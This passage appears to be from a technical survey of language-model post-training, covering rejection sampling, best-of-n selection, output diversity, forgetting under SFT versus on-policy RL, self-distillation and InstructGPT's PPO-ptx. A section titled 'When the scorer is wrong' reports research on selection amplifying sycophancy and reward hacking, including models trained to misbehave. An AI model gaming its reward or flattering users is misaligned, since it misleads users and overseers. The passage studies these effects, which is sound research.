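The evidence for both the problem and the fix is thin. Meta noticed the weaker rhyming through "qualitative analysis", meaning that people read the poems, and the paper gives no score for it. The team writes that the fix "effectively addressed" the problem and improved performance considerably, but says openly that it presents no figures, so one can't calculate how much of the loss was recovered. Meta also retrained its reward models on new preference data every week and kept collecting prompts, so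 version 4 differed from version 3 in more than its pool of samples. Without a version 4 trained only on recent samples for comparison, any of these changes could explain the improvement.

The explanation is still plausible. A remark in the paper about sampling temperature suggests that each new version started again from the base model. If so, skills could pass from one version to the next mainly through the training samples, and a round with few good poems would have left the next model little to learn from. Bringing back older samples would fix this problem.

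Meta kept using rejection sampling for Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes sampling 10 to 30 answers per prompt, usually from the best model of the previous round but sometimes from the checkpoint that was strongest at a particular capability. Using these checkpoints may also keep a skill from disappearing from the sampled answers, though Meta doesn't present it as a fix for forgetting.

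### Pairs and correctness checks

Keeping only the best answer to each prompt wastes most of the answers generated. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), a tutorial, points out that sampling ten candidates for each of 100,000 prompts takes a million generations and yields 100,000 training examples. It adds that a model that isn't trained on the discarded answers doesn't learn why they were bad.

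A common variant also keeps the worst answer and trains on the two as a DPO pair. In the bread example, the answer that scored 1.9 is the preferred answer and the one that scored −0.7 is the rejected answer. A model's own samples don't always work better than a fixed preference dataset. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice* that using the model's own samples made DPO three times as effective for Llama-3, but only 0.4 times as effective for Zephyr, another open model. They propose that a model needs varied examples early in alignment and benefits from high-quality ones only later.

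There is some evidence that training on pairs does less harm than training on winners alone. *Progress or Regress?* (2024) trained models over several rounds on grade-school word problems and tested them on algebra from a harder collection. Repeated SFT lowered the algebra scores, as did alternating SFT with DPO, but repeated DPO raised them. However, all three procedures shifted the models towards easier problems and widened the performance gap between groups of problems.

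The other variant replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether a final answer matches the known one or a program passes its tests, and the developer trains on the answers that pass. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, found this simple method competitive with PPO and GRPO on reasoning tasks. GRPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt, and most of its remaining advantage came from skipping prompts on which every sampled answer was wrong. DeepSeek used samples filtered this way as a warm-up before reinforcement learning.

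A correctness check doesn't reward length or flattery, but it biases the training set towards easy problems, because a prompt that the model never solves adds nothing to the set. This may partly explain the drift towards easy problems reported in *Progress or Regress?*.

### When the scorer is wrong

Selection amplifies whatever goes along with a high score, including the reward model's mistakes. Africa and Mani (2026) prove in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* that if higher-scoring answers are more likely to have any given fault, choosing the top-scoring answer makes that fault more common, and drawing more samples never reduces the effect. Selection makes the fault rarer when higher-scoring answers are less likely to have it.

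As an extreme case, suppose that 20% of a model's answers flatter the user and that the reward model always scores flattering answers highest. The best of four samples is then flattering whenever at least one of the four is, which happens 59% of the time (1 − 0.8⁴). With 32 samples, the rate rises to 99.9%. If flattery were unrelated to the score, the rate would stay at 20% for any number of samples.

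Real reward models have similar but weaker biases. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five high-quality reward models and still found problems with length, sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts) and overconfidence, as well as a newly discovered bias towards the style of particular models.

Africa and Mani tested seven related training methods on 108 open models that they had trained to misbehave. Several of the methods choose among candidate answers, though they usually score them by the model's own confidence or with a ranking model. Sycophancy, measured by whether a model confirmed a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem, usually increased. It fell in only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method. Reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task) and a broader kind of misbehaviour usually declined. Their ablations suggest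 that training on the model's own answers, even without selection, caused much of this decline, while selection and self-revision contributed to the rise in sycophancy. Because the faults were introduced deliberately, the size of the effect in an ordinary assistant is unknown.

A scorer that helps when selecting from a few samples can also do harm when selecting from many. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), a trusted reward model labelled 12,600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and weaker reward models were trained on its labels. When the weaker models were used for best-of-$n$ selection, the trusted model's score for the selected answers often rose and then fell as $n$ grew, and in some cases it fell from the start. Noise in the labels made the problem worse.

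The same can happen on problems with definite answers. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) traces it to the top end of the score distribution, where the highest-scoring answer may be right or wrong. Suppose that half the answers are right, with scores averaging 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the wrong ones average 0 with a standard deviation of 2. Picking the higher-scoring of two answers raises accuracy from 50% to 59%. But because the wrong answers' scores spread more widely, an answer that scores above about 2.8 is more likely to be wrong than right. The chance that at least one answer scores that high is about 20% with four samples and more than 80% with 32, and with enough samples the top-scoring answer is almost always wrong.

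The usual defence is to retrain the reward model on the current model's answers as tuning goes on, which is why Meta collected new preference data before each version of Llama 2. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this over four rounds, using PPO instead of rejection sampling and a small model with 410 million parameters. Retraining helped, and pooling the preference data from every round worked much better than using only the latest. Restarting each round from the SFT model was the most robust choice but left less room for improvement. After four rounds, the tuned model still exploited the reward model to some extent.

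### Narrower answers

Repeated selection can also make a model's answers more alike. Suppose a model tries approach A on 70% of its attempts at a type of problem and approach B on the other 30%, and that A succeeds 50% of the time and B 10%. A's share of the correct answers is then 92%. If the model learns to use the two approaches in that proportion and the developer filters its new answers, A's share rises to 98%. The average score improves, but the model has nearly stopped trying B, which may be the only approach that works on certain hard problems.

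Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2026), in *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*, looked for this on programming problems that Qwen3-4B, a small open model, had solved at most twice in 64 attempts. They sampled solutions to each training problem, kept the correct ones, and fine-tuned the model on them. The table gives the percentage of similar test problems that each model solved in at least one of 1, 8 or 64 attempts:

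| Training data | 1 attempt | 8 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.5 | 3.6 | 21.9 |
| 4 ordinary samples per problem | 0.7 | 4.9 | 19.8 |
| 4 ordinary samples, higher temperature | 1.0 | 6.5 | 22.4 |
| 64 ordinary samples | 1.0 | 6.3 | 21.5 |
| 4 samples, each with a different approach | 4.1 | 14.3 | 30.2 |

Ordinary rejection sampling made the model slightly more reliable on a single attempt but reduced the range of problems it could solve at all. The loss was only 2.1 points, and it disappeared when the team sampled at a higher temperature, which makes the text more varied. On two other sets of programming problems, the average for 64 attempts did not fall.

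The last row shows a much larger effect. Gurung and colleagues had the model list several approaches to each problem, then gave it one approach at a time as a hidden instruction. They trained it on the correct solutions with the instruction removed. Even training only on the incorrect solutions from this procedure raised the score for 64 attempts to 29.1%, so variety in the training data apparently mattered more than filtering out incorrect solutions.

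Dong and colleagues had already seen in RAFT that sampling temperature affects the variety of the trained model's output. They measured variety as the share of distinct word pairs in that output. With eight answers per prompt, this share fell from 0.250 to 0.230 after training on samples drawn at a temperature of 0.7, but rose to 0.263 at a temperature of 1.0.

However, measuring the variety of wording can miss a loss in the variety of meanings, which matters more. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed two tuning pipelines and found that the variety of meanings dropped while the variety of wording held steady or increased. RAFT's result at a temperature of 1.0 therefore doesn't establish that the model's ideas stayed as varied as before. Other training methods can cause this loss too. It began at SFT in one pipeline and at DPO in the other, and *I've Seen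 How This Goes* (2026) reports a decline at every stage from the pretrained model to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

Vocabulary can become less varied over successive generations even when each one restarts from the original weights and only text is passed on. *Break Step* (2026) describes a loop in which a model continues 4,200 prompts, a quality filter keeps 2,100 of the results, and a fresh copy of the base model trains on them. Variety fell quickly in the StableLM models and more slowly in the Qwen models. The experiment reused the same random seed for sampling in each generation, which may have accelerated the decline.

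Less variety in a model's answers is not always a loss, since a question about a capital city needs only one answer. In *Llama 2*, Meta sampled 25 answers to each of ten factual and ten creative prompts at a range of temperatures. Successive versions of the model gave increasingly uniform answers to the factual prompts but kept more of their variety on the creative ones.

### Skills missing from the prompts

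If no tuning prompt asks for a translation, no translation enters the training set, and selecting the model's best answers protects that skill no better than the KL penalty does. The declines in translation and reading comprehension that Lin and colleagues measured came from this method, so training on the model's own answers did not prevent them.

Rejection sampling may cause more capability loss than reinforcement learning, which also trains on the model's own answers. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning on a model's own outputs with reinforcement learning and found that, at a similar gain on the target task, fine-tuning caused a significantly larger drop on other tasks.

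The Llama 2 repair doesn't solve this problem, because it can restore only skills that an earlier batch of prompts exercised. To preserve translation skill, a developer has to include translation prompts in the batch and use a scorer that can distinguish good translations from bad ones, or protect the skill with a method other than selection.

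## Why a model's own answers disturb it less

The usual explanation for why rejection sampling should do little damage is that a model has to change little to favour answers to which it already assigns a high probability. The arithmetic of supervised fine-tuning supports this for a single training step. At each position in a training answer, the loss raises the network's score for the next token in proportion to one minus that token's current probability. This factor is 0.1 for a token with a probability of 90% and 0.99 for one with a probability of 1%. Answers sampled from the model consist mostly of likely tokens, so they change the scores less than most text from elsewhere does.

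Rejection sampling also uses a scorer to select among the answers the model writes. Without selection, the model would learn nothing on average. Suppose it starts its answers with "Yes" 70% of the time and "No" 30% of the time, and trains on one fresh sample. A "Yes" sample pushes it towards "Yes" by only 0.3, while a "No" sample pushes it towards "No" by 0.7. The average push is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 towards "Yes" and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 towards "No", so the two cancel. Selection upsets this balance and so determines what the model learns. The source of the answers should then affect how much this learning disturbs everything else the model does, and one can test that by keeping the selection rule fixed and changing the source.

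### Same filter, different sources

*Retaining by Doing*, by a team at Princeton, comes close to this test. The team used four models that already followed instructions: Llama 3 with 1 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 and 7 billion. They trained each model on one of three target tasks: IFEval, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) or Countdown (combining given numbers into an equation that reaches a target). They measured forgetting as the average drop in accuracy on the tasks they had not trained on, including competition mathematics and two safety tests.

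Every method used the same kind of automatic correctness check. SFT trained on correct answers from a 70B Llama model. Self-SFT trained on the correct answers among five that the model had written before training began, which amounts to one round of rejection sampling with a correctness check in place of a reward model. Under GRPO, the model wrote new answers at every step. For the two small models, the drops on other tasks were as follows, in percentage points (a negative drop is an improvement):

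| Model and target task | SFT on the 70B model's answers | Self-SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, IFEval | 26.2 | 6.9 | 1.6 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 28.9 | 34.6 | 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 24.2 | 25.3 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, IFEval | 6.2 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | 11.9 | 14.0 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 29.5 | 19.5 | 0.9 |

Switching to the model's own answers reduced forgetting in three of the six cases and increased it in the other three. The average drop fell from 21.2 points to 17.2, compared with about half a point for GRPO. So using the model's own answers seems to explain little of the difference from GRPO when the model writes them only once, before training. The drops alone aren't enough to confirm this, because the methods also gained different amounts on the target tasks.

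For the two larger models, the paper gives gains as well. Each cell shows the gain on the target task, then the drop on the others:

| Method | Llama 8B, IFEval | Llama 8B, MMLU | Llama 8B, Countdown | Qwen 7B, IFEval | Qwen 7B, MMLU | Qwen 7B, Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 25.2 / 27.8 | 11.1 / 38.5 | 25.5 / 36.4 | 24.2 / 5.6 | 9.4 / 14.6 | 10.4 / 29.2 |
| REINFORCE | 17.8 / 7.7 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 11.9 / −0.1 |
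| GRPO | 18.4 / 3.4 | 14.6 / −0.2 | 60.4 / −0.5 | 17.0 / 0.2 | 8.4 / 0.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

On Countdown, GRPO raised the Llama model's accuracy by 60 points with no average loss elsewhere. SFT raised it by less than half as much and caused an average loss of 36 points elsewhere. Low forgetting under reinforcement learning therefore isn't just a result of the model learning little.

Besides using the model's own answers, GRPO differs from SFT in that it normally includes a KL penalty and weights each answer by its relative score, called an advantage estimate. The Princeton team removed the penalty and found a similar trade-off between gain and drop in every case except Llama models trained on IFEval. To test the advantage estimate, they used REINFORCE, an older algorithm that works without one. Models trained with REINFORCE learned less on most tasks than those trained with GRPO, but forgot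 similarly little. The team concluded that on-policy data was the main protection against forgetting.

The exceptions matter because IFEval is the target task most like preference tuning. When IFEval was the target, Llama 8B lost 7.7 points with REINFORCE and 3.4 with GRPO, though the gains were nearly the same. The penalty and the advantage estimate may therefore help limit the loss when the goal is to change how a model responds to instructions in general.

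GRPO also learns from wrong answers, by making them less likely. *RL's Razor* tests whether this matters, using chemistry questions and a 3B Qwen model. Its "1–0 Reinforce" method draws new samples from the model at every step and trains only on the correct ones. It preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO. SimPO, a relative of DPO that learns from pairs of answers, was given right and wrong answers from other models and caused about as much forgetting as SFT. Since 1–0 Reinforce is rejection sampling with a correctness check and new samples at every step, this is good evidence for that form of rejection sampling.

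### How fresh the answers have to be

Developers rarely draw new samples at every step, because generating text is slow. The Princeton team therefore tried Iterative-SFT, in which the model writes new answers at the start of each pass through the prompts. They ran it on the two Qwen models, with IFEval and MMLU as targets. Iterative-SFT reached accuracy comparable to or higher than SFT on the 70B model's answers, with what the paper calls "mild to no forgetting". The paper charts these results against GRPO's without stating the values, so readers can't calculate an exact recovered share for Iterative-SFT, the procedure closest to ordinary rejection sampling.

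Fresh samples probably matter because a model's old answers stop being typical of it as training changes it. In the "Yes" and "No" example, the pushes cancel only while the samples match the model's current probabilities. Repeated training on the same batch keeps raising the probability of the same answers, however likely they have become.

The versions of rejection sampling described earlier differ a good deal by this standard. Dong and colleagues drew new answers after every 2,048 prompts, more often than Iterative-SFT, whose training sets had 12,000 and 13,000 prompts. Meta's smaller Llama 2 models learned from the 70B model's answers, so they are closer to the SFT column in the tables above.

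Saved answers can still help if they come from a suitable run. *Retaining by Doing* also reports that SFT on the answers a model produced during a GRPO run did marginally worse than GRPO on the target tasks and caused slightly more forgetting. A developer could therefore do the fresh sampling once and reuse the answers.

### Forward and reverse KL

The Princeton team explain their results with two directions of the KL divergence. Let $p$ be the ideal model for the training objective and $q$ the model in training. For a prompt $x$, the two directions, each summed over all possible answers $y$, are

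$$\text{forward: } \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}[p\|q]=\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)},\qquad \text{reverse: } \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}[q\|p]=\sum_y q(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{q(y\mid x)}{p(y\mid x)}$$

Forward KL is large when the trained model assigns too little probability to answers the ideal model would give, because it averages over the ideal model's answers. Reverse KL averages over the trained model's own answers, so it is large when those answers are unlikely under the ideal model.

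An invented example with three possible answers makes the difference concrete. The ideal model splits its probability almost evenly between two good answers, A and B, and rarely gives C, which is bad:

| | A | B | C | Forward KL (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal model | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% | – | – |
| Model that spreads its answers | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.36 | 0.91 |
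| Model that settles on one answer | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.59 | 0.63 |

Forward KL is lower for the model that spreads its answers, even though a third of them are bad, while reverse KL is lower for the model that has nearly stopped giving B.

SFT on answers drawn from the ideal model minimizes forward KL, because its loss equals the forward KL plus a constant. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimizes reverse KL. Its ideal model is the reference model reweighted by $\exp(r/\beta)$, as in the derivation of DPO, and the objective $J$ that it maximizes becomes

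$$J=-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}[q\|p]+\beta\log Z(x)$$

where the last term doesn't depend on the trained model.

The experimental results look puzzling if reverse KL lets a model abandon good answers, because reinforcement learning should then forget more than SFT. The Princeton team did find this expected pattern in a simulation that represents the model as a bell curve over a line. The curve starts over a region representing old knowledge and has to move to one representing the new task. By the time it covered 90% of the new region, it had lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old one under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL.

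The order changed when the model's distribution had two humps from the start. One held 75% of the probability and covered the old knowledge, and the other held 25% and lay near the new task, three units short of the target. Forward KL draws its samples from the new region, where this model had little probability. It stretched the nearby hump, then took probability from the old one, which lost 0.12 of its overlap. A lower learning rate protected the old hump, but the model then failed to learn the task. Reverse KL draws its samples from the model itself, and it moved the smaller hump to the new task while leaving the old one largely intact.

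A language model presumably resembles the second case, since it can already produce many kinds of answer. The example also suggests that training a model on its own answers protects it less when the desired behaviour is far from anything it already does. When the team increased the distance between the smaller hump and its target to between four and six units, reverse KL began to damage the old hump too.

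### Distance from the starting model

*RL's Razor* explains the same pattern by how far a model moves from its starting point, rather than by its distance from an ideal model. The paper proves that, when samples are marked correct or incorrect, keeping only the correct ones gives the distribution closest to the original among those that never give a wrong answer.

Suppose a model solves a type of problem by method A in 30% of its attempts and by method B in 10%, and fails in the rest. Keeping only its correct answers gives a training set of 75% A and 25% B, at a KL divergence of 0.92 nats from the original model. Demonstrations that always use B would also be correct, but their divergence is 2.30 nats. If they instead use a third method that the model uses once in 10,000 attempts, the divergence is 9.2 nats. Training on any of these sets teaches the model to answer correctly, but the second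 and third also push it to make changes that correctness doesn't require.

The proof is about the selected answers and doesn't cover the model after training. A further result is that reinforcement learning converges to the closest fully correct model, but this assumes mathematical conditions that neural networks generally don't meet.

The paper tested whether distance from the original model predicts forgetting by training a small network on two tasks, recognizing clothing in pictures and naming a digit with the same parity as a handwritten one. For an even digit, any even label counted as right. The network was then fine-tuned on digits alone to measure how much worse it became at recognizing clothing. SFT used arbitrary correct labels, such as 0 for every even digit, while reinforcement learning rewarded any label of the right parity. Across the runs, the KL divergence from the original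 network on the digit task explained nearly all the variation in forgetting ($R^2$ = 0.96). Changes in the weights or internal activations explained 58% at most.

In the most informative run, the team used SFT on correct labels that they had calculated to stay as close as possible to the original model's probabilities. The resulting model forgot less than one trained with reinforcement learning. This is evidence against any special benefit from the reinforcement learning algorithm, and it suggests that on-policy data helps only because it tends to keep the change to the model small.

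In language models the relationship was weaker but still substantial, with an $R^2$ of 0.71. The team trained the 3B Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, without a KL penalty, and compared dozens of hyperparameter settings. As target accuracy rose, reinforcement learning left scores on older benchmarks nearly unchanged, while SFT lowered them. The team also repeated the chemistry experiment with SFT at 3B, 7B and 14B. Larger models started from higher scores but still lost old abilities as they improved at chemistry.

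Some of the loss under SFT apparently went beyond a change in answer format. At similar accuracy on the new task, the model's internal representations of unrelated Wikipedia paragraphs had a similarity score of 0.94 with the original model's after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.56 after SFT.

*Retaining by Doing* gives reason for caution about using KL as a general predictor of forgetting. On its small models, the correlation between the two was only 0.52. GRPO always had the smallest KL of the three methods and forgot least. But between SFT and Self-SFT, the model with the smaller KL forgot less in only two of six comparisons. This may be partly because tasks with longer answers produce larger KL values. The Llama model had a KL of 70.6 nats under GRPO on Countdown and lost nothing on average, while the Qwen model had a KL of 3.0 nats under Self-SFT on MMLU and lost 14 points. The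 paper also measured KL on only 100 examples. A developer can probably use KL to compare runs on one task, but a single threshold for all tasks would be misleading.

### Rewriting answers in the model's own style

In self-distillation, the model learns from someone else's demonstration through text it produces itself. No scorer has to rank its answers, so the source of the answers can be separated from their selection by reward.

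In *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024) had a 7B Llama 2 chat model rewrite the training answers once, before fine-tuning. They showed the model each instruction with its reference answer and asked it to respond in its own way. For mathematics problems, they kept a rewritten answer only if its final result matched the reference answer's, and otherwise used the original.

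Fine-tuning on examples of software function calls lowered the model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 29.4% to 21.5%. Fine-tuning on rewritten examples instead kept it at 29.1%, recovering 96% of the loss, and also slightly raised the score on function calls, from 34.8% to 36.6%. Rewriting helped less with other combinations of training data and test. After training on programming data, mathematics accuracy was 23.2% with the original answers and 24.9% with the rewritten ones, so rewriting recovered only 27% of the loss.

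The largest effect was on general helpfulness. GPT-4 rated the model's answers above those of an older OpenAI model 66.0% of the time before fine-tuning on mathematics problems and 23.4% afterward. Rewriting restored the rate to 66.7%. General knowledge barely changed under either method, so rewriting may have mainly preserved how the model answers, which terse worked solutions could easily disrupt. It protected safety training less well. The share of safe responses to adversarial prompts fell from 88.9% to 54.8%, and rewriting raised it only to 65.6%.

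Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, made the process on-policy, so the model learns from an expert's answer while training on text it generated itself. The same model serves as both teacher and student. The teacher receives the question and the expert's answer, while the student receives only the question. The student generates a response, and training moves its probabilities at each token towards the teacher's.

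They tested this on a 7B Qwen model whose average accuracy on six older benchmarks was 65.5%:

| New task | New-task accuracy: before / SFT / self-distillation | Older benchmarks after SFT | Older benchmarks after self-distillation | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 32.1 / 66.2 / 70.2 | 53.4 | 64.5 | 92% |
| Tool use | 42.9 / 63.2 / 70.6 | 56.0 | 65.4 | 99% |
| Medicine | 30.1 / 35.5 / 40.2 | 60.2 | 65.4 | 98% |

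Unlike many remedies, this one did not reduce the gain in the new skill. Some capability was still lost, though the averages don't show it. After chemistry training, instruction following fell from 74.3% to 66.8%, compared with a fall to 35.3% under SFT.

The method needed about 2.5 times the computation of SFT and four times the training time. It depends on the model's ability to learn from an example in its prompt. A 3B model did this too poorly and ended up behind SFT on the new task, while the 14B model beat SFT by seven points. The team also found it hard to teach a model to write out its reasoning if it didn't already do so, which fits the simulation in which a distant target caused forgetting.

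Training on the student's own text helped even when the teacher was the same. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model on a fixed set of the teacher's answers, it used tools more accurately than a model trained with ordinary SFT, but less accurately than one trained on-policy. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that, on a programming task, SFT on the teacher's successful answers led to less learning and more forgetting than on-policy self-distillation. The source of the samples may matter more than the direction of the KL divergence, since forward KL worked best in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments even though their derivation uses reverse KL.

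In *TMS* (trajectory-mixed supervision), Khan, Liu and colleagues approximate training on a model's current answers by using a changing set of examples from its earlier checkpoints. This requires no reward model or correctness check. They report a better trade-off between accuracy and retention than with ordinary or iterative SFT, though reinforcement learning still retained the most.

### Rewritten refusals

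Researchers have also applied this idea to safety tuning, where some of the largest losses occur. Xie and colleagues suspected that safety datasets damage reasoning models because the text comes from other models or people. In February 2026 they described distribution-grounded refinement, in which the target model rewrites each example's reasoning and final response in its own words. They keep the original text if the rewrite exceeds 5,000 tokens or comments on the rewriting task.

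They report a gain of 30.2% on DirectRefusal, the dataset of short fixed refusals. This is a gain of 30.2 percentage points over plain SFT, and the model still ended up less accurate than before safety training. Its average on four reasoning tests had been 57.8%:

| Safety dataset | Reasoning after plain SFT (%) | Reasoning after rewriting (%) | Recovered share | Safety average: plain / rewritten (%) |
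|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 77% | 99.5 / 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 20% | 98.4 / 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 58% | 98.4 / 98.4 |

Even with rewritten data, the model lost between 9.1 and 15.5 points. These tests also limited each answer to 5,000 tokens, so the exact losses remain uncertain.

The benefit was greatest for DirectRefusal, whose original examples all share one short piece of reasoning. Rewriting probably made the examples longer and more varied as well as more natural to the model, and the comparison can't separate these effects. Training on fewer examples might also have helped. Xie and colleagues found that reasoning declined further as they added original safety examples, and that ten examples were enough for effective refusals. A developer should therefore try a much smaller dataset before attributing the whole benefit to rewriting.

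### Evidence against a general rule

A model's own answers are not always the better training data. Sun and colleagues, whose results for Llama-3 and Zephyr are in the previous section, tested five model families and two preference-tuning methods. They also proposed an algorithm for finding when a model stops needing varied examples and starts to benefit from high-quality ones.

Their study measures how well preference tuning works, so it does not contradict the finding that on-policy data reduces forgetting. But if a model learns only 0.4 times as much from its own answers, it may forget less simply because it has changed less. *Retaining by Doing* avoids this problem on tasks where GRPO gained more than SFT, but preference tuning may not behave the same way. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) makes the related point that learning in self-distillation depends on how diverse the original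 model's answers are.

Fresh samples also don't guarantee retention. *iSDFT* (2026) cites work by Wang and colleagues in which forgetting increased in models tuned over several rounds, despite on-policy supervision.

The comparison also depends on the learning rate. *On-Policy Adaptation Mitigates Hyperparameter-Sensitive Forgetting in Vision-Language Models*, presented at ICML 2026, compares SFT and GRPO on a Qwen vision-language model, using two standard sets of labelled images as the target tasks. GRPO caused little forgetting under all the settings. Forgetting under SFT varied greatly, and high learning rates improved accuracy on the target images but caused severe losses elsewhere. A study that runs SFT only at a single high learning rate could therefore exaggerate the advantage of on-policy data.

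A lower learning rate doesn't seem to remove the whole difference. In *Retaining by Doing*, cutting the rate for Self-SFT to a tenth reduced forgetting, but the model did not reach the same target accuracy even after ten passes through the data instead of two. *RL's Razor* also compared methods at several learning rates, and SFT still had the worse trade-off. The vision study adds evidence that some of the damage lasts. After SFT on a spatial reasoning task, the part of the network that processes images performed worse than the original even after retraining, but after GRPO it performed about as well as the original.

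### From correct answers to preferred ones

Most of these experiments reward correct answers on a narrow task or teach from demonstrations. Preference tuning usually aims to improve answers to almost any request, as judged by a reward model. The explanation is therefore weaker for preference tuning, because a correctness check sets a stopping point. If a model already answers correctly 25% of the time, keeping only its correct answers requires a shift of $\ln 4$, or 1.39 nats. A reward model can nearly always rank one answer above another, even when both are good, so repeated selection can keep moving the model long after users would stop noticing any improvement.

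On-policy data alone also did not prevent capability loss in InstructGPT or the models that Lin and colleagues tuned, which all lost points on translation and reading comprehension. GRPO's near-zero losses on MMLU and Countdown are therefore a poor predictor of the losses from preference tuning in general.

The large recovered shares in this section come from comparing self-generated text with SFT on text from other sources. A developer choosing between rejection sampling and PPO has on-policy data either way, so these results give no reason to expect rejection sampling to cause less forgetting than PPO. They are more relevant to a developer who trains with DPO on a fixed set of other models' answers. The SimPO run suggests that this kind of training can cause as much forgetting as SFT, but it used a single chemistry task, a 3B model and pairs labelled by correctness.

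A direct test would run the same preference-tuning method twice with the same reward model, once on the model's own answers and once on another model's. It would stop both runs at the same independently judged preference gain, then compare translation, reading comprehension and other skills the prompts don't cover. It seems reasonable to expect fresh self-generated answers to cause less unnecessary change than a fixed outside dataset, but none of the experiments described here runs this test, so the size of the benefit for preference tuning is unknown.

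## Mixing pretraining text into reinforcement learning

A developer can add text from the pretraining dataset to keep French in the training even when the tuning prompts contain no translation. OpenAI did this for InstructGPT after its first tuned models lost points on reading comprehension. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* calls the method PPO-ptx. At every update, the model learns partly from the reward model's scores and partly from passages drawn at random from GPT-3's pretraining data. The paper calls the PPO-ptx models "InstructGPT" and those trained with reinforcement learning but without the added text "PPO".

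### The objective

PPO-ptx adds one term to the penalized reward that plain PPO maximizes:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\ y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\left[r_\phi(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{pretrain}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(z)\big]$$

The first expectation is the average reward minus the KL penalty, with the SFT model as the reference. In the second, $z$ is a passage of pretraining text and $\log\pi_\theta(z)$ is the sum of the log-probabilities the model assigns to its tokens. Pretraining raises this same sum. The coefficient $\gamma$ sets the weight of the new term, and $\gamma=0$ gives plain PPO.

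Suppose the next word in some French context is "pain" 60% of the time. The pretraining term's average push on that word's score equals the true frequency minus the model's probability. If the model also gives "pain" a probability of 60%, the pushes cancel, as they did for "Yes" and "No" in the previous section. If reinforcement learning lowers the probability to 35% as a side effect, the average push becomes +0.25. The term therefore has little effect while the old predictions are intact, and its corrections grow as those predictions get worse.

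The KL penalty doesn't have this effect on French because it covers only the tuning prompts. Unlike other data the model didn't generate, pretraining text shouldn't disturb the model much, because pretraining has already fitted the model to this kind of text.

### One training step

OpenAI used $\beta=0.02$, $\gamma=27.8$ and eight pretraining examples for every episode, meaning one answer to one prompt. Training runs as follows:

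1. The model answers a batch of 512 prompts. A reward model with 6 billion parameters scores each answer, and the trainer subtracts the KL penalty.
2. The trainer splits the batch at random into eight minibatches of 64 answers.
3. For one minibatch, it computes the PPO gradient, the direction in which to change the weights so that answers with better-than-expected rewards become more likely.
4. It then computes the gradient that makes pretraining passages more likely, multiplies it by 27.8 and adds it to the PPO gradient. At a ratio of eight to one, this step uses 512 passages.
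5. It updates the weights with the sum and goes on to the next minibatch.

After one pass through the eight minibatches, the model answers a new batch of prompts. A full run has 256,000 episodes, or about 500 batches, and uses about 4,000 updates and two million pretraining passages. There are about 31,000 different prompts, so the model answers each one roughly eight times.

The two gradients differ in natural size, so a $\gamma$ of 27.8 doesn't make old text count 28 times as much as reward. Raising the ratio of pretraining passages, here eight to one, makes the estimate of the pretraining gradient less noisy but doesn't change its weight. OpenAI found that with a ratio of four, the model often got steadily worse at predicting pretraining text over the run. In preliminary experiments, a ratio of 32 gave better human ratings but took a few times as long, so eight was a compromise.

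### How much of the loss came back

The paper's appendix has scores for the pretrained, PPO and PPO-ptx models at three sizes. Four of its tests cover the main losses. DROP asks questions about a passage that require counting or comparing, and SQuADv2 asks for an answer from a passage or a statement that the passage doesn't contain one. OpenAI scored both with F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer. HellaSwag asks which of several continuations makes sense (accuracy), and the translation test goes from French to English (BLEU, which measures overlap in short runs of words). These are the results for the 175B models, on a scale of 0 to 100, with the share of the loss that PPO-ptx recovered:

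| Test and prompt | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP, few-shot | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 | 74% |
| SQuADv2, few-shot | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 | 101% |
| HellaSwag, few-shot | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 | 191% |
| French to English, few-shot | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 | 76% |
| DROP, zero-shot | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 | 15% |
| SQuADv2, zero-shot | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 | 78% |
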